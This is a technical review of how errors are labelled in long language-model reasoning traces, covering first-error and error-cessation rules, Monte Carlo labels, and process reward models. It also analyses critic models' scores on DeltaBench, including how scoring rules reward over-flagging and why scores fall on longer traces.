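Under the older convention, annotators find the first wrong step and label every step before it right. Researchers then leave out the later steps or treat them all as wrong. This suits short worked solutions, in which models rarely go back to revise earlier steps.

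Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, express this formally. They label the beginning of a solution, up to step t, instead of the step by itself. The label y(t) is 1 if there is an error anywhere in that beginning and 0 if there is none, so it can never go back down:

y(t + 1) ≥ y(t)

Like Zheng and colleagues, they consider it unclear whether a step that inherits an error can be correct.

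This does little harm in a conventional solution. One ProcessBench problem asks how many ways 14 delegates from three countries can sit in a row if each country's delegates stay together. The solution sets up the right product, then multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. The only remaining step gives that number as the answer, so it makes sense to call that step wrong too.

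Suppose a trace has 100 steps, with a mistake in step 5 that the model corrects in step 6. If researchers leave out everything after step 5, they lose 95% of the trace. If they count those steps as wrong, they mislabel 95 sound steps, including the one with the correct answer.

The convention is still in use. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents its PRM's low reward for every step after the first error as a strength. This is reasonable for its examples, which are conventional solutions. Jia and colleagues also limit their main analysis to reasoning without self-correction.

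### Error propagation and error cessation

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, proposed two rules for the steps that follow a mistake:

- **Error propagation:** a step is wrong if it builds on earlier wrong steps without correcting them or introducing a new approach.
- **Error cessation:** a step is right, despite the earlier errors, if it corrects them or introduces a new approach that has no errors.

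A step that makes a new mistake of its own is wrong in any case.

One of their examples is an 11-step trace about which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. In step 5 the model divides the wrong way round and gives Briana a speed of 0.625 instead of 1.6. It ranks the runners using that figure in step 6 and repeats the ranking in step 7. In step 8 it checks the calculations, but inverts the division again and confirms the result. In step 9 it notices that 4 / 2.5 can't be 0.625 and corrects the ranking. Steps 5 to 8 are therefore wrong, and steps 9 to 11 are right.

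The rules are less clear about a sound step unrelated to the mistake. Suppose a proof has two separate cases and the model makes an error in the first. Work on the second case doesn't build on the error, so propagation shouldn't apply. But Yang and colleagues used a language model to label the steps, and they prompted it to mark a step wrong if it came after an error and offered neither a correction nor a new idea. If the labelling model followed this literally, it could mark sound work on the second case as wrong.

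### One trace under three rules

In Monte Carlo labelling, researchers cut the trace off after a step, have a model continue from there several times, and count how many continuations reach the correct answer. This requires no judgement of the step itself. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two labels based on this count. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

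The following invented trace shows how the rules differ. The problem is to find the remainder when the sum of the divisors of 36 is divided by 4. The sum is (1 + 2 + 4) × (1 + 3 + 9) = 7 × 13 = 91, so the answer is 3. The model writes 12 instead of 13, but corrects the mistake when it checks the result. The last column gives hard Monte Carlo labels.

| Step | First error | Propagation and cessation | Monte Carlo |
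|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Factors 36 as 2² × 3² | Right | Right | Right |
| 2. Calculates the sum as 7 × 12 = 84 | Wrong | Wrong | Right, if any continuation recovers |
| 3. Concludes that the remainder is 0 | Left out or wrong | Wrong | Right, if any continuation recovers |
| 4. Lists the divisors as a check and gets 91 | Left out or wrong | Right | Right |
| 5. Divides 91 by 4 and answers 3 | Left out or wrong | Right | Right |

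If six of eight continuations from step 2 recovered, the step's soft label would be 0.75 and its hard label would be 1. If the model never checked its work, all eight would probably give the wrong answer, 0, and both labels would be 0.

Suppose a critic flags steps 2 and 3. Its F1 is 1.00 under propagation and cessation. If researchers treat every step after the first error as wrong, the critic has missed steps 4 and 5, and its F1 is 0.67. Under the Monte Carlo labels, there may be no wrong steps, which would make both flags false alarms.

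### Why Monte Carlo labels are unreliable

According to Xie and colleagues, these labels can mark a wrong step as correct because the model later recovers, or a sound step as wrong because the model goes wrong afterwards. The first mistake is more likely with reasoning-trained models, since they often go back over their work.

A stronger model won't necessarily give better labels. Xie and colleagues used seven Qwen models to generate hard labels for part of PRM800K and compared them with the human labels. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. A stronger model can solve more problems from a sound step, but it can also reach the right answer from more wrong steps.

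Yang and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on the model. They had two fine-tuned models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, produce hard labels for every step of 1,000 solutions. The labels matched for only 79% of the steps. When two right-or-wrong labels differ, one must be wrong, so the two models' error rates add up to at least 21%. The rates could be much higher, because both models can make the same mistake. Agreement also fell as the number of steps rose, so the method seems least dependable on long traces, where a critic would be most useful.

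This method also takes a lot of computing. Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours to label nearly a million steps using eight continuations for each, which is over 80 seconds of GPU time per step.

### What Yang and colleagues found

Yang and colleagues first tested three existing PRMs on two sets of traces. All the traces reached the correct answer, but those in the second set contained mistakes that the model had corrected. The table shows how often each PRM judged a trace correct.

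| PRM | Traces without errors | Traces with corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The drop depends partly on what counts as wrong. A PRM that has learned to reject any solution with an error is working correctly when it rejects these traces, because they contain errors. The test also favors lenient PRMs, since one that approved everything would score 1.00 on both sets.

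The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million samples labelled under their two rules. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to write traces with its own step markers, because splitting at blank lines produced too many steps. The traces averaged 5,376 tokens and 13.1 steps on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. These steps average about 410 tokens, longer than DeltaBench's sections.

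A language model labelled the steps, given the correct answer. Human annotators accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The annotators saw each label and the model's reasons before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree, though they still rejected a third of GPT-4o's labels.

The step-level test used 800 solutions labeled by o1 and human annotators. The new PRM had the highest F1, at 0.828. However, these scores appear to measure how well a PRM recognizes correct steps, whereas DeltaBench's measure how well a critic finds wrong sections. Yang and colleagues say the PRMs with very high recall tend to label wrong steps as correct, which makes sense only if recall means the share of correct steps that the PRM approves.

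One can estimate how well the PRMs find wrong steps, given the share of right steps in the test set. The published scores imply that this share was at most about 61%. The last two columns below use an assumed share of 60%.

| PRM | Precision, right steps | Recall, right steps | F1, right steps | Wrong steps caught (estimate) | F1, wrong steps (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' PRM | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 | 79% | 0.76 |
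| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 | 16% | 0.26 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 0.640 | 0.963 | 0.758 | 19% | 0.30 |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd data | 0.613 | 0.994 | 0.758 | 6% | 0.11 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 | 96% | 0.66 |

The new PRM comes first either way, but Skywork's moves from last place to second. Skywork's PRM rejects most of the right steps, which lowers its published score, but it also catches nearly all the wrong ones. The estimates for the lenient PRMs depend heavily on the assumed share of right steps. If half the steps were right, Qwen's PRM would catch 44% of the wrong ones instead of 16%, though the order of the six would stay the same.

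A PRM that approved every step would get an F1 of 0.75 on right steps under the same assumption, so 0.828 is less impressive than it looks. The new PRM also had the advantage of training on labels that followed the same rules as the test, while the other PRMs learned from labels made in other ways.

Choosing among finished answers avoids that problem, because the correct answer doesn't depend on how anyone labels the steps. When the PRMs chose from 64 answers to each MATH500 problem, the new one picked a correct answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best. On AIME 2024 it tied for first, with 8 of the 30 problems correct. Yang and colleagues also used the PRMs to guide the reasoning by choosing among eight candidates at each step. Here the new PRM led by one percentage point on MATH500 and by one problem on AIME.

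The new PRM had a larger lead in a test with traces from a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The researchers picked ten traces for each AIME 2024 problem, at most two of them correct. The new PRM chose a correct trace for 16 problems when the researchers cut the traces at reflection words and for 15 when they cut at blank lines, compared with 11 and 10 for the best of the older PRMs.

The new PRM also did better than one trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions. Choosing from 64 answers to each MATH500 problem, it scored 78.6% against the other's 76.0% when Qwen wrote the answers, and 51.8% against 43.6% when Llama did. For this comparison, the researchers trained it on only about a million of the labelled steps.

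None of these comparisons isolates the value of the labels after the first error. Yang and colleagues measured this value by training one PRM on all the steps and another on the same traces cut off at the first error. Training on the full traces raised the MATH500 score by only 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on how many answers the PRM had to choose from. On AIME 2024, it led to one or two more problems being solved.

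The researchers then gave the second PRM extra traces until both had the same number of labelled steps. The PRM trained on full traces lost most of its advantage on MATH500 but stayed ahead by one or two problems on AIME. Labels after the first error therefore seem useful mainly because they provide more training data per trace. They may also teach a PRM to recognize recoveries, but a difference of one or two problems is weak evidence for that.

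### Reasoning as a graph

Propagation and cessation describe a trace as a sequence in which errors start and stop. Another approach records which earlier steps each step depends on. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call these earlier steps premises, and define a step's premises as the smallest set needed to verify it. Linking every step to its premises turns the solution into a graph.

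They divide errors into two kinds. A *native error* is a mistake in the step itself, such as a miscalculation. An *accumulation error* is a step that is valid in isolation but has at least one wrong premise. In the divisor example, step 2 is a native error and step 3 is an accumulation error. Step 4 lists the divisors directly, so it doesn't depend on the mistake and is correct. The graph would also keep the second case of the proof from being marked wrong, because its premises don't include the error in the first.

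To find errors, a language model first identifies each step's premises. It then checks the step for mathematical mistakes and for consistency with those premises, without seeing the rest of the solution. A program follows the links between steps and their premises to find the accumulation errors. This method identified errors more accurately than giving the model all the previous steps, by 6 to 16 percentage points.

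Those tests used conventional solutions to school and competition problems. Traces would add a difficulty because a correction often refers to the mistake. Step 9 of the runners example mentions the earlier figure of 0.625 to reject it. If the model listed step 5 as a premise of step 9, the correction would count as an accumulation error. The graph would need a separate kind of link for rejecting a claim.

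Jia and colleagues suggest letting later steps delete parts of the graph. At each point, the graph would contain only the claims the model still accepts, and it would be wrong if any of those claims were false or didn't follow from the ones before. In the divisor example, the graph becomes wrong at step 2, when the model adds 84. It becomes right again at step 4 if the model replaces 84 with 91. A PRM could then judge a step by whether it made the graph more or less likely to contain an error.

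Jia and colleagues haven't tested this proposal. It also assumes that the claims each step withdraws have already been identified, and identifying them is a large part of what makes traces hard to read. If the model lists the divisors and answers 3 without mentioning 84, whoever builds the graph must decide whether the model has withdrawn 84.

### Using the correction as evidence

Xie and colleagues keep Monte Carlo labelling but change which continuations count as successes. A language model checks each continuation that reaches the correct answer, and those that explicitly correct the step under review to get there count as failures for that step. In the divisor example, a continuation containing "the second factor should be 13" would now count against step 2.

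Using a 7-billion-parameter model to check for corrections raised the labels' accuracy on the PRM800K sample from 61.0–66.5% to 66.7–69.3%. About three labels in ten were still wrong, perhaps partly because the check covers only explicit corrections. A continuation that replaced 84 with 91 with no mention of the change could still count in favour of step 2.

The check also doesn't help with sound steps that fail because the model makes a mistake later. Xie and colleagues therefore trained a PRM on the filtered labels, replaced any label that differed greatly from the PRM's score with that score, and repeated the process. The average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after filtering and 57.4 after the repeated training. ProcessBench only tests whether a model can find the first error, so these gains don't show whether the PRM can recognize a recovery.

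### Errors in abandoned attempts

Under error cessation, a correction changes the labels from that point on, but the original mistake is still labeled wrong. A critic listing every error must include mistakes from attempts that the model has abandoned. Those mistakes disappear from Jia and colleagues' graph once the model withdraws them. Which approach is better depends partly on whether such mistakes still affect the answer.

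*ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how steps depend on each other and found that most wrong steps played no part in deriving the final answer. In a manual check of these unused errors, 40% were unused because the model had switched to another strategy and 33.3% because it had explicitly corrected them. Another 10% rested on assumptions that the model later rejected. In the traces of GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, however, relatively few errors on AIME problems went unused.

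But an abandoned attempt can still influence what the model writes next. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) tested this by deleting failed branches from partial traces and having two models continue them. Deletion raised the chance of reaching the correct answer by roughly 8–14%. Replacing the branch with a short summary also helped, though less. The paper concludes that models do not fully "unsee" past mistakes. Deletion also removes the branch's correct steps and shortens the trace, so removing the mistakes may not explain the whole improvement.

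These findings are compatible, because a failed attempt can steer the model towards a bad idea without supplying any step of the final derivation. An error in a dropped attempt could also become relevant again if the model returns to it. *ARBOR* (2026) reports that models returned to branches they had left too early in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the task.

Someone checking only whether the final answer is well supported can reasonably ignore a mistake that the model has withdrawn and not used again. The mistake still matters for training, because rewarding that step would encourage the model to repeat it. One set of labels can serve both purposes if it records whether the model withdrew each error. *AbductionBench* (2026) similarly has a language model keep separate counts of the wrong claims that a model never identifies as wrong and those it identifies and corrects.

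## Asking a language model to list the errors

He et al. released DeltaBench in February 2025 and tested 17 language models on it as critics. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, with an F1 of 41%, and the reasoning-trained models did worse than several ordinary ones. Newer reasoning-trained critics have since passed 41%, but DeltaBench rewards critics for flagging many sections, so it is hard to tell how much better they are at finding errors.

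### The problems, traces and annotators

The problems came from public collections and included olympiad mathematics, contest programming, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and questions from the Chinese civil service exam.

After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 17,510 problems. Six ordinary language models tried to solve each one, and the researchers used their success rates to measure its difficulty. They then sampled evenly across difficulty levels and 48 subcategories, so that easy problems and popular topics wouldn't dominate. They also removed incomplete problems and ones with wrong reference solutions.

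The researchers checked answers to choose traces that were likely to contain errors. They used rules and a language model for mathematics, and a language model alone for science and general reasoning. They ran programs against test cases and had a language model judge the results.

| Subject | Traces in DeltaBench | Generated traces judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 562 | 72% |
| Programming | 373 | 61% |
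| Physics, chemistry and biology | 154 | 58% |
| General reasoning | 147 | 59% |

DeltaBench's 1,236 traces average 4,418 tokens and range from 180 to 13,246. The longest is about as long as GPT-5's average output on AIME 2025, so the traces are short by current standards.

The annotators included 74 people with a master's or doctorate in mathematics, computer science, physics, chemistry or biology. Some worked directly for the researchers and others for two outside companies. Each annotator first checked the problem and the model's final response, then went through the trace section by section. The groups' assignments partly overlapped, so the researchers could compare their labels and require revisions when agreement was too low. Five algorithm specialists also made spot checks. The paper doesn't give the agreement rate, so it's unclear what score a careful human critic would get.

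The critics had a simpler task than the annotators. They only had to identify which sections contained errors, and could get credit without explaining those errors correctly.

### Scores of early-2025 critics

The table shows ten of the 17 critics. Recall and precision are averages over traces, like F1.

| Critic | Type | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Ordinary | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
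| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Ordinary | 39.7% | 37.0% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ordinary | 35.5% | 30.3% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning-trained | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 32.3% | 28.1% | 27.3% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning-trained | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning-trained | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9% |
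| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 17.2% | 18.7% | 16.3% |

In an average trace, GPT-4-turbo missed over 40% of the wrong sections, and more than 60% of its flags were false alarms. The other critics missed more.

The ranking doesn't follow the models' general ability. GPT-4o-mini scored seven points higher than GPT-4o, even though it is a smaller version of that model. o1-mini had been the best critic on ProcessBench's short solutions, but it came near the bottom here.

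Mathematics was the hardest subject for 14 of the 17 critics. GPT-4-turbo's F1 was 38% in mathematics, 43% in programming, 46% in science and 42% in general reasoning. Scores also fell as traces got longer.

The critics also detected some types of error better than others. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors but only 23% on strategy errors, where the model chooses an unsuitable approach. Most of the other critics were weakest on strategy errors too. This makes sense because every line of an unsuitable approach can be correct. The critic has to recognize that the approach won't solve the problem, which may not be obvious until much later in the trace.

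### Why the reasoning-trained critics did badly

He and colleagues examined the critics that did poorly and found two common failures besides ordinary misjudgements.

Some critics didn't follow the instructions. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output) often solved the problem themselves instead of criticizing the trace, which earns no credit even if the solution is right. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview also had some trouble. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, had a similar problem when they used a distilled model to write critiques for training. The model often failed to reach a clear verdict, so they had GPT-4 rewrite its critiques.

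As critics, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to treat the trace as correct without examining it thoroughly. GPT-4o rarely made this mistake, and it always followed the instructions.

In both failures, the critic finds none of the true errors in a trace, so its F1 for that trace is zero. DeltaBench's other accuracy figures show how often this happened. The last two columns of the next table give a critic's average score divided by the share of traces in which it found at least one error.

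| Critic | Found the first error | Found any error | F1, all traces | F1 where it found any | Precision where it found any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.0% | 69.2% | 40.8% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 50.9% | 30.9% | 61% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.7% | 42.4% | 27.3% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.6% | 42.2% | 26.7% | 63% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 40.8% | 28.4% | 70% | 80% |

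DeepSeek-R1 had a low overall score because it found no errors in 59% of the traces. In the rest, it had the highest F1 of the five models, and about 80% of its flags were right, compared with 54% for GPT-4-turbo.

These figures suggest that a prompt that made DeepSeek-R1 examine every trace could have raised its score considerably. They don't prove that it was the better judge when it followed the instructions, because the traces in which it found something may have had more obvious errors. It may also have raised false alarms in the other traces, which these columns leave out.

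### Models as critics of their own traces

He et al. also compared how well models criticized their own traces and those of other models. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking all did worse on their own. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose F1 was 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. This must be a relative drop, since its average F1 was 28%.

Differences in the difficulty of the traces could explain part of the gap, since DeepSeek-R1 makes few of the calculation errors that critics find most easily. However, they can't easily explain why all three models did worse on their own work. If difficulty were the only cause, the model with the easiest traces should have done better on its own traces than on the other models' traces.

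A more likely explanation is that a model often repeats its own misunderstanding. If it misread the problem when writing the trace, it may misread the problem the same way when checking the trace, and the faulty section will then look correct. Using a model from another company as the critic might avoid this, although models trained on similar data can share misunderstandings.

### What flagging everything would score

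Nearly all the traces in DeltaBench contain errors, so a critic biased toward reporting an error in every trace has an advantage. At the extreme, such a critic could flag every section without reading the trace.

In the invented trace used earlier to illustrate the measures, sections 5, 9 and 12 out of 16 were wrong. Flagging all 16 would give an F1 of 0.32. In general, if k of a trace's n sections are wrong, flagging all of them gives:

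F1 = 2k / (n + k)

If every trace were like this one, flagging everything would have beaten 14 of the 17 critics, including GPT-4o and all the reasoning-trained models. The real traces vary, so this isn't an estimate of what the strategy would score on DeltaBench.

The benchmark's scoring code may make it even more effective. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang et al.), which tested DeltaBench, describes two rules in the code that the DeltaBench paper doesn't mention in its account of the metrics. The code counts a section as a target if the annotators marked it as wrong or useless, and it drops any flags after the last section they marked.

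The next table applies these rules to the same trace. In the last row, sections 7 and 14 are sound but useless.

| Rule | Flags counted | Targets | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag counts | 16 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Flags after section 12 are dropped | 12 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Useless sections are also targets, and flags after section 14 are dropped | 14 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

GPT-4-turbo's score was 0.41. If the published scores follow the same rules, a critic that names only the wrong sections, as the prompt asked, loses recall for each useless section it leaves out.

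In tests by He et al., a process reward model's F1 rose from 29% to 46% when they used a cutoff that flagged more sections. They considered the higher figure an overestimate. They didn't make a similar adjustment for the prompted critics, which flagged sections without a set cutoff.

DeltaBench also provides little evidence about false alarms on traces without errors. Most of the traces that the three models generated passed the automatic checks, so a critic in ordinary use would often read traces with few errors or none. A critic like o1-preview, which tends to judge traces correct, might do relatively better on those traces.

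### Tests on single steps and claims

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues used DeltaBench in a test that exposes critics that flag too many steps. They took equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps from its mathematics traces. For each step, they gave the critic the problem and the reasoning up to that point, and asked whether the latest step was correct. A critic that flags every step is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing at random.

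The table assumes that a critic flagged every right step that it didn't accept.

| Critic | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.9% | 45.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' trained critic | 52.8% | 31.8% |

Llama flagged 95% of the wrong steps, but it also flagged almost every right one. GPT-4o flagged right and wrong steps in these traces equally often. It could do the task on PRM800K's tidier solutions, where it flagged 67% of the wrong steps and 30% of the right ones.

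The labels may account for some of the difference. A critic might reject a correct step because of an earlier mistake in the same trace. This would happen more often in DeltaBench, where nearly every trace contains errors.

The trained critic did better because it learned from a competition between two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One copy rewrote correct steps to introduce subtle mistakes, the other tried to catch them, and each earned a reward for beating the other. To ensure that the mistakes damaged the solution, the researchers kept a rewritten step only if a model reached the right answer at least 75% of the time when continuing from the original step and never when continuing from the rewritten one.

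After two rounds of this training, the critic's average accuracy on right and wrong steps from DeltaBench was 60.5%, up from 54.9% before the competition. The critic had trained only on short solutions, so some of what it learned carried over to long traces, but it still missed nearly half of the wrong steps.

This critic also checked a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's steps as the model wrote them. The model rewrote each rejected step, up to five times. Its accuracy rose from 87.7% to 92.3% on MATH500 but fell from 53.8% to 52.6% on AIME 2024. Taking the most common of five answers, without the critic, gave 92.2% on MATH500 and 70.0% on AIME. Adding the critic to that method raised the scores to 94.0% and 73.3%, though the AIME gain is equivalent to one problem.

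*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) later reported more success with a small ordinary model, GPT-4o-mini. The model checked whether each claim in a DeltaBench trace followed from the claims before it. The average of its recall on right claims and its recall on wrong claims was about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the average was only 52%.

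They also tried checking each claim using only the earlier claims that the critic had accepted, to stop earlier mistakes from misleading it. If the critic was unsure about an earlier claim, they repeated the check with and without that claim and averaged the results. This greatly improved error detection in long artificial chains of reasoning, but made almost no difference on DeltaBench, where average recall with GPT-4o-mini stayed at 70%.

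The 70% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's result in the single-step test. The two studies divided the traces differently and asked different questions, and the share of wrong claims in the later study was not 50%. Still, the result suggests that how researchers ask the question can matter as much as which model they use.

### Critics from 2026

In a study from August 2026, Wang and colleagues ran three newer critics on DeltaBench: GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from early 2026, and the open model gpt-oss-120b. All three reason before answering, and the researchers set their reasoning effort to high.

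The prompt was much more detailed than a request for the numbers of the sections containing errors. The critic had to quote each faulty claim, explain what was wrong with it, give the correct value and rate the error's severity. It had to leave out any complaint vague enough to apply to another problem, and flag every step that built on an earlier error.

The researchers also tested a jury of three gpt-oss critics. Each read the trace independently and listed its errors. The critics then discussed their lists under a moderator that could see the discussion but not the trace. A simpler version skipped the discussion and kept every section that at least one critic had flagged.

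The table includes DeltaBench's macro-F1 and three scores based on every section of every trace, with no flags dropped. The last column and last row are calculated from the published figures.

| Critic | Macro-F1 | Recall, all sections | Precision, all sections | F1, all sections | Sections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, best of three runs | 39.7% | 42.6% | 20.2% | 27.4% | 24% |
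| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.4% | 50.7% | 17.3% | 25.8% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 62.5% | 17.1% | 26.9% | 42% |
| Three gpt-oss critics, all flags kept | 48.2% | 61.5% | 17.2% | 26.9% | 41% |
| Three gpt-oss critics, after discussion | 47.9% | 63.6% | 16.8% | 26.6% | 43% |
| Flagging everything | Unknown | 100% | 11% | 21% | 100% |

The best reasoning-trained critics now score higher on macro-F1 than GPT-4-turbo, which scored 40.8% in 2025. GPT-5.4 scores about six points higher than GPT-4-turbo and Claude Opus 4.6 about three points higher, while a single gpt-oss critic still scores slightly lower. The best critics lead the first reasoning-trained critics by much more, since o1-preview scored 27.0% and DeepSeek-R1 28.4%.

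The comparison was not controlled, because Wang and colleagues didn't run GPT-4-turbo or any other ordinary model with their prompt. They say the prompt probably accounts for part of the improvement. They also left out ten of the longest traces because Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty responses to them. It is therefore still unclear whether reasoning before answering makes a model a better critic of long traces.

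The scores for all sections are less encouraging. GPT-5.4 flagged about 42% of the sections, and 17% of those were targets, compared with about 11% of all sections. Its F1 score was six points higher than if it had flagged every section.

These scores also show how much DeltaBench's macro-F1 rewards flagging more sections. Keeping every flag from three gpt-oss critics raised macro-F1 by more than eight points over the best single critic. But F1 over all sections fell slightly, because many of the extra flags were false alarms. GPT-5.4's lead over a single gpt-oss critic also disappears when F1 is computed over all sections.

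Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to right and wrong sections, is a fairer measure because flagging every section scores only 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 61.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.8%, and the single gpt-oss critics scored 59.4% to 60.5%. The newer critics can tell right sections from wrong ones to some extent, but their scores differ much less than they do on macro-F1.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. The prompt told critics to flag steps that build on an error, and if DeltaBench's annotators marked only the original mistake, those flags would count as false alarms. Wrong and useless sections together make up only 11% of the data in the later study by Wang and colleagues, which is odd because He and colleagues reported that 27% of sections were redundant. The annotations that Wang and colleagues used may not mark every useless section.

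GPT-5.4 did far better with the same prompt on Hard2Verify, a set of orderly written solutions to competition problems, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the model's low precision.

### False alarms and the use of the critic's list

Wang and colleagues also ran a jury of four open models on the 1,920 Nemotron traces from AIME 2026. The jury flagged an error in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers (97%) and in 505 of the 1,536 traces with right answers (33%).

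Some of these 505 cases may be real errors, since a trace can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. In one trace, the model wrote that a set couldn't have a certain property if it contained consecutive numbers. In the next step it gave the correct rule, which excludes only sets with three consecutive numbers. The jury correctly flagged the first statement as a minor error, but the mistake didn't affect the answer. Without human labels, there is no way to know how many of the jury's other flags were justified.

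The jury's severity ratings distinguished traces with wrong answers from those with right answers better than whether the jury had flagged any error. Traces with wrong answers averaged 2.31 errors that the jury rated as fatal, while those with right answers averaged 0.17. A reviewer could use the ratings to decide which traces to read first, but Wang and colleagues haven't checked them against human judgement.

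*ReasoningLens* (2026) describes a test that could measure false alarms more directly. GPT-5.4 takes long traces that it has judged free of errors, inserts errors of chosen types, and adjusts the text to keep it coherent. Researchers could give a critic both versions of the same trace and compare its flags. Inserting errors would also ensure enough examples of rare types. However, any mistake that GPT-5.4 missed would remain in the supposedly clean traces, and inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

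Even an imperfect list of errors can be useful. Wang and colleagues gave the jury's findings back to Nemotron and had it solve the 877 flagged problems again. Its accuracy on these problems rose from 57.6% to 71.2% when it received only the locations of the errors, and to 76.2% when it also received the explanations and severity ratings. With all of this information, it corrected 181 of its 372 wrong answers, compared with 146 for locations alone, and changed 18 right answers to wrong ones, compared with 27.

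The five-point difference is good evidence that the explanations and ratings contained useful information, because both sets of retries used the same locations. The rise from 57.6% is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't report a retry with no feedback, and a model that solves 80% of these problems on average would probably correct some of its wrong answers on a second attempt.

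## How the length of the trace changes detection

Critics do worse on longer traces. He and colleagues grouped DeltaBench traces by length and found that critics such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but every critic's F1 was much lower at 4,000 to 7,000. The average DeltaBench trace has 4,418 tokens, so the drop affects ordinary traces as well as unusually long ones.

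Length made less difference to the PRMs' scores than to the critics'. He et al. attribute this to PRMs scoring one section at a time, while a critic takes in the whole trace at once. The PRMs' scores also had less room to fall, since the six tested had an average F1 of about 14%, compared with 27% for the 17 critics.

### Possible causes

One possible cause is that a longer trace gives a critic that reasons before answering more to write as well as more to read. On Hard2Verify, where solutions average about 2,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 14,500 output tokens per solution, according to figures in Wang and colleagues' *Reasoning Jury*. At the same ratio, it would need over 90,000 tokens to check a 13,000-token trace. The 24,000-token output limit may therefore have been too low for the ten long DeltaBench traces for which it returned nothing.

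Longer traces may also contain more errors. This lowers recall if a critic tends to stop after listing two or three. But F1 also depends on how common the errors are. Suppose a critic always flags half of the wrong sections and a tenth of the right ones:

| Sections | Wrong sections | Correct flags, on average | False alarms, on average | F1 from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
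| 24 | 6 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.38 |

If a critic is equally good at judging short and long traces, its F1 stays the same when errors increase in proportion to length, but falls when the extra sections are correct. Part of the drop in F1 on DeltaBench's longer traces could therefore come from the scoring.

Correct passages might also make the critic less accurate. After twenty correct sections, it may read the next one less carefully, or it may spend its effort on repeated checks in the trace that contain no errors.

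Harder problems are another likely cause, because they tend to produce longer traces. Wang and colleagues note that the ten traces Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't process came mostly from the hardest mathematics problems. Comparing traces of the same problem would control for difficulty, but the longer trace would probably still contain more errors. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* found that shorter traces were more often correct even within the same question.

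Finally, a claim and the step that depends on it may be further apart in a longer trace. This matters little for calculation errors, but a critic may miss that a formula doesn't apply if the relevant condition is 5,000 tokens back. People have this difficulty too. Readers interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described long traces as repetitive and poorly structured, and several couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model had corrected itself or switched to another line of reasoning.

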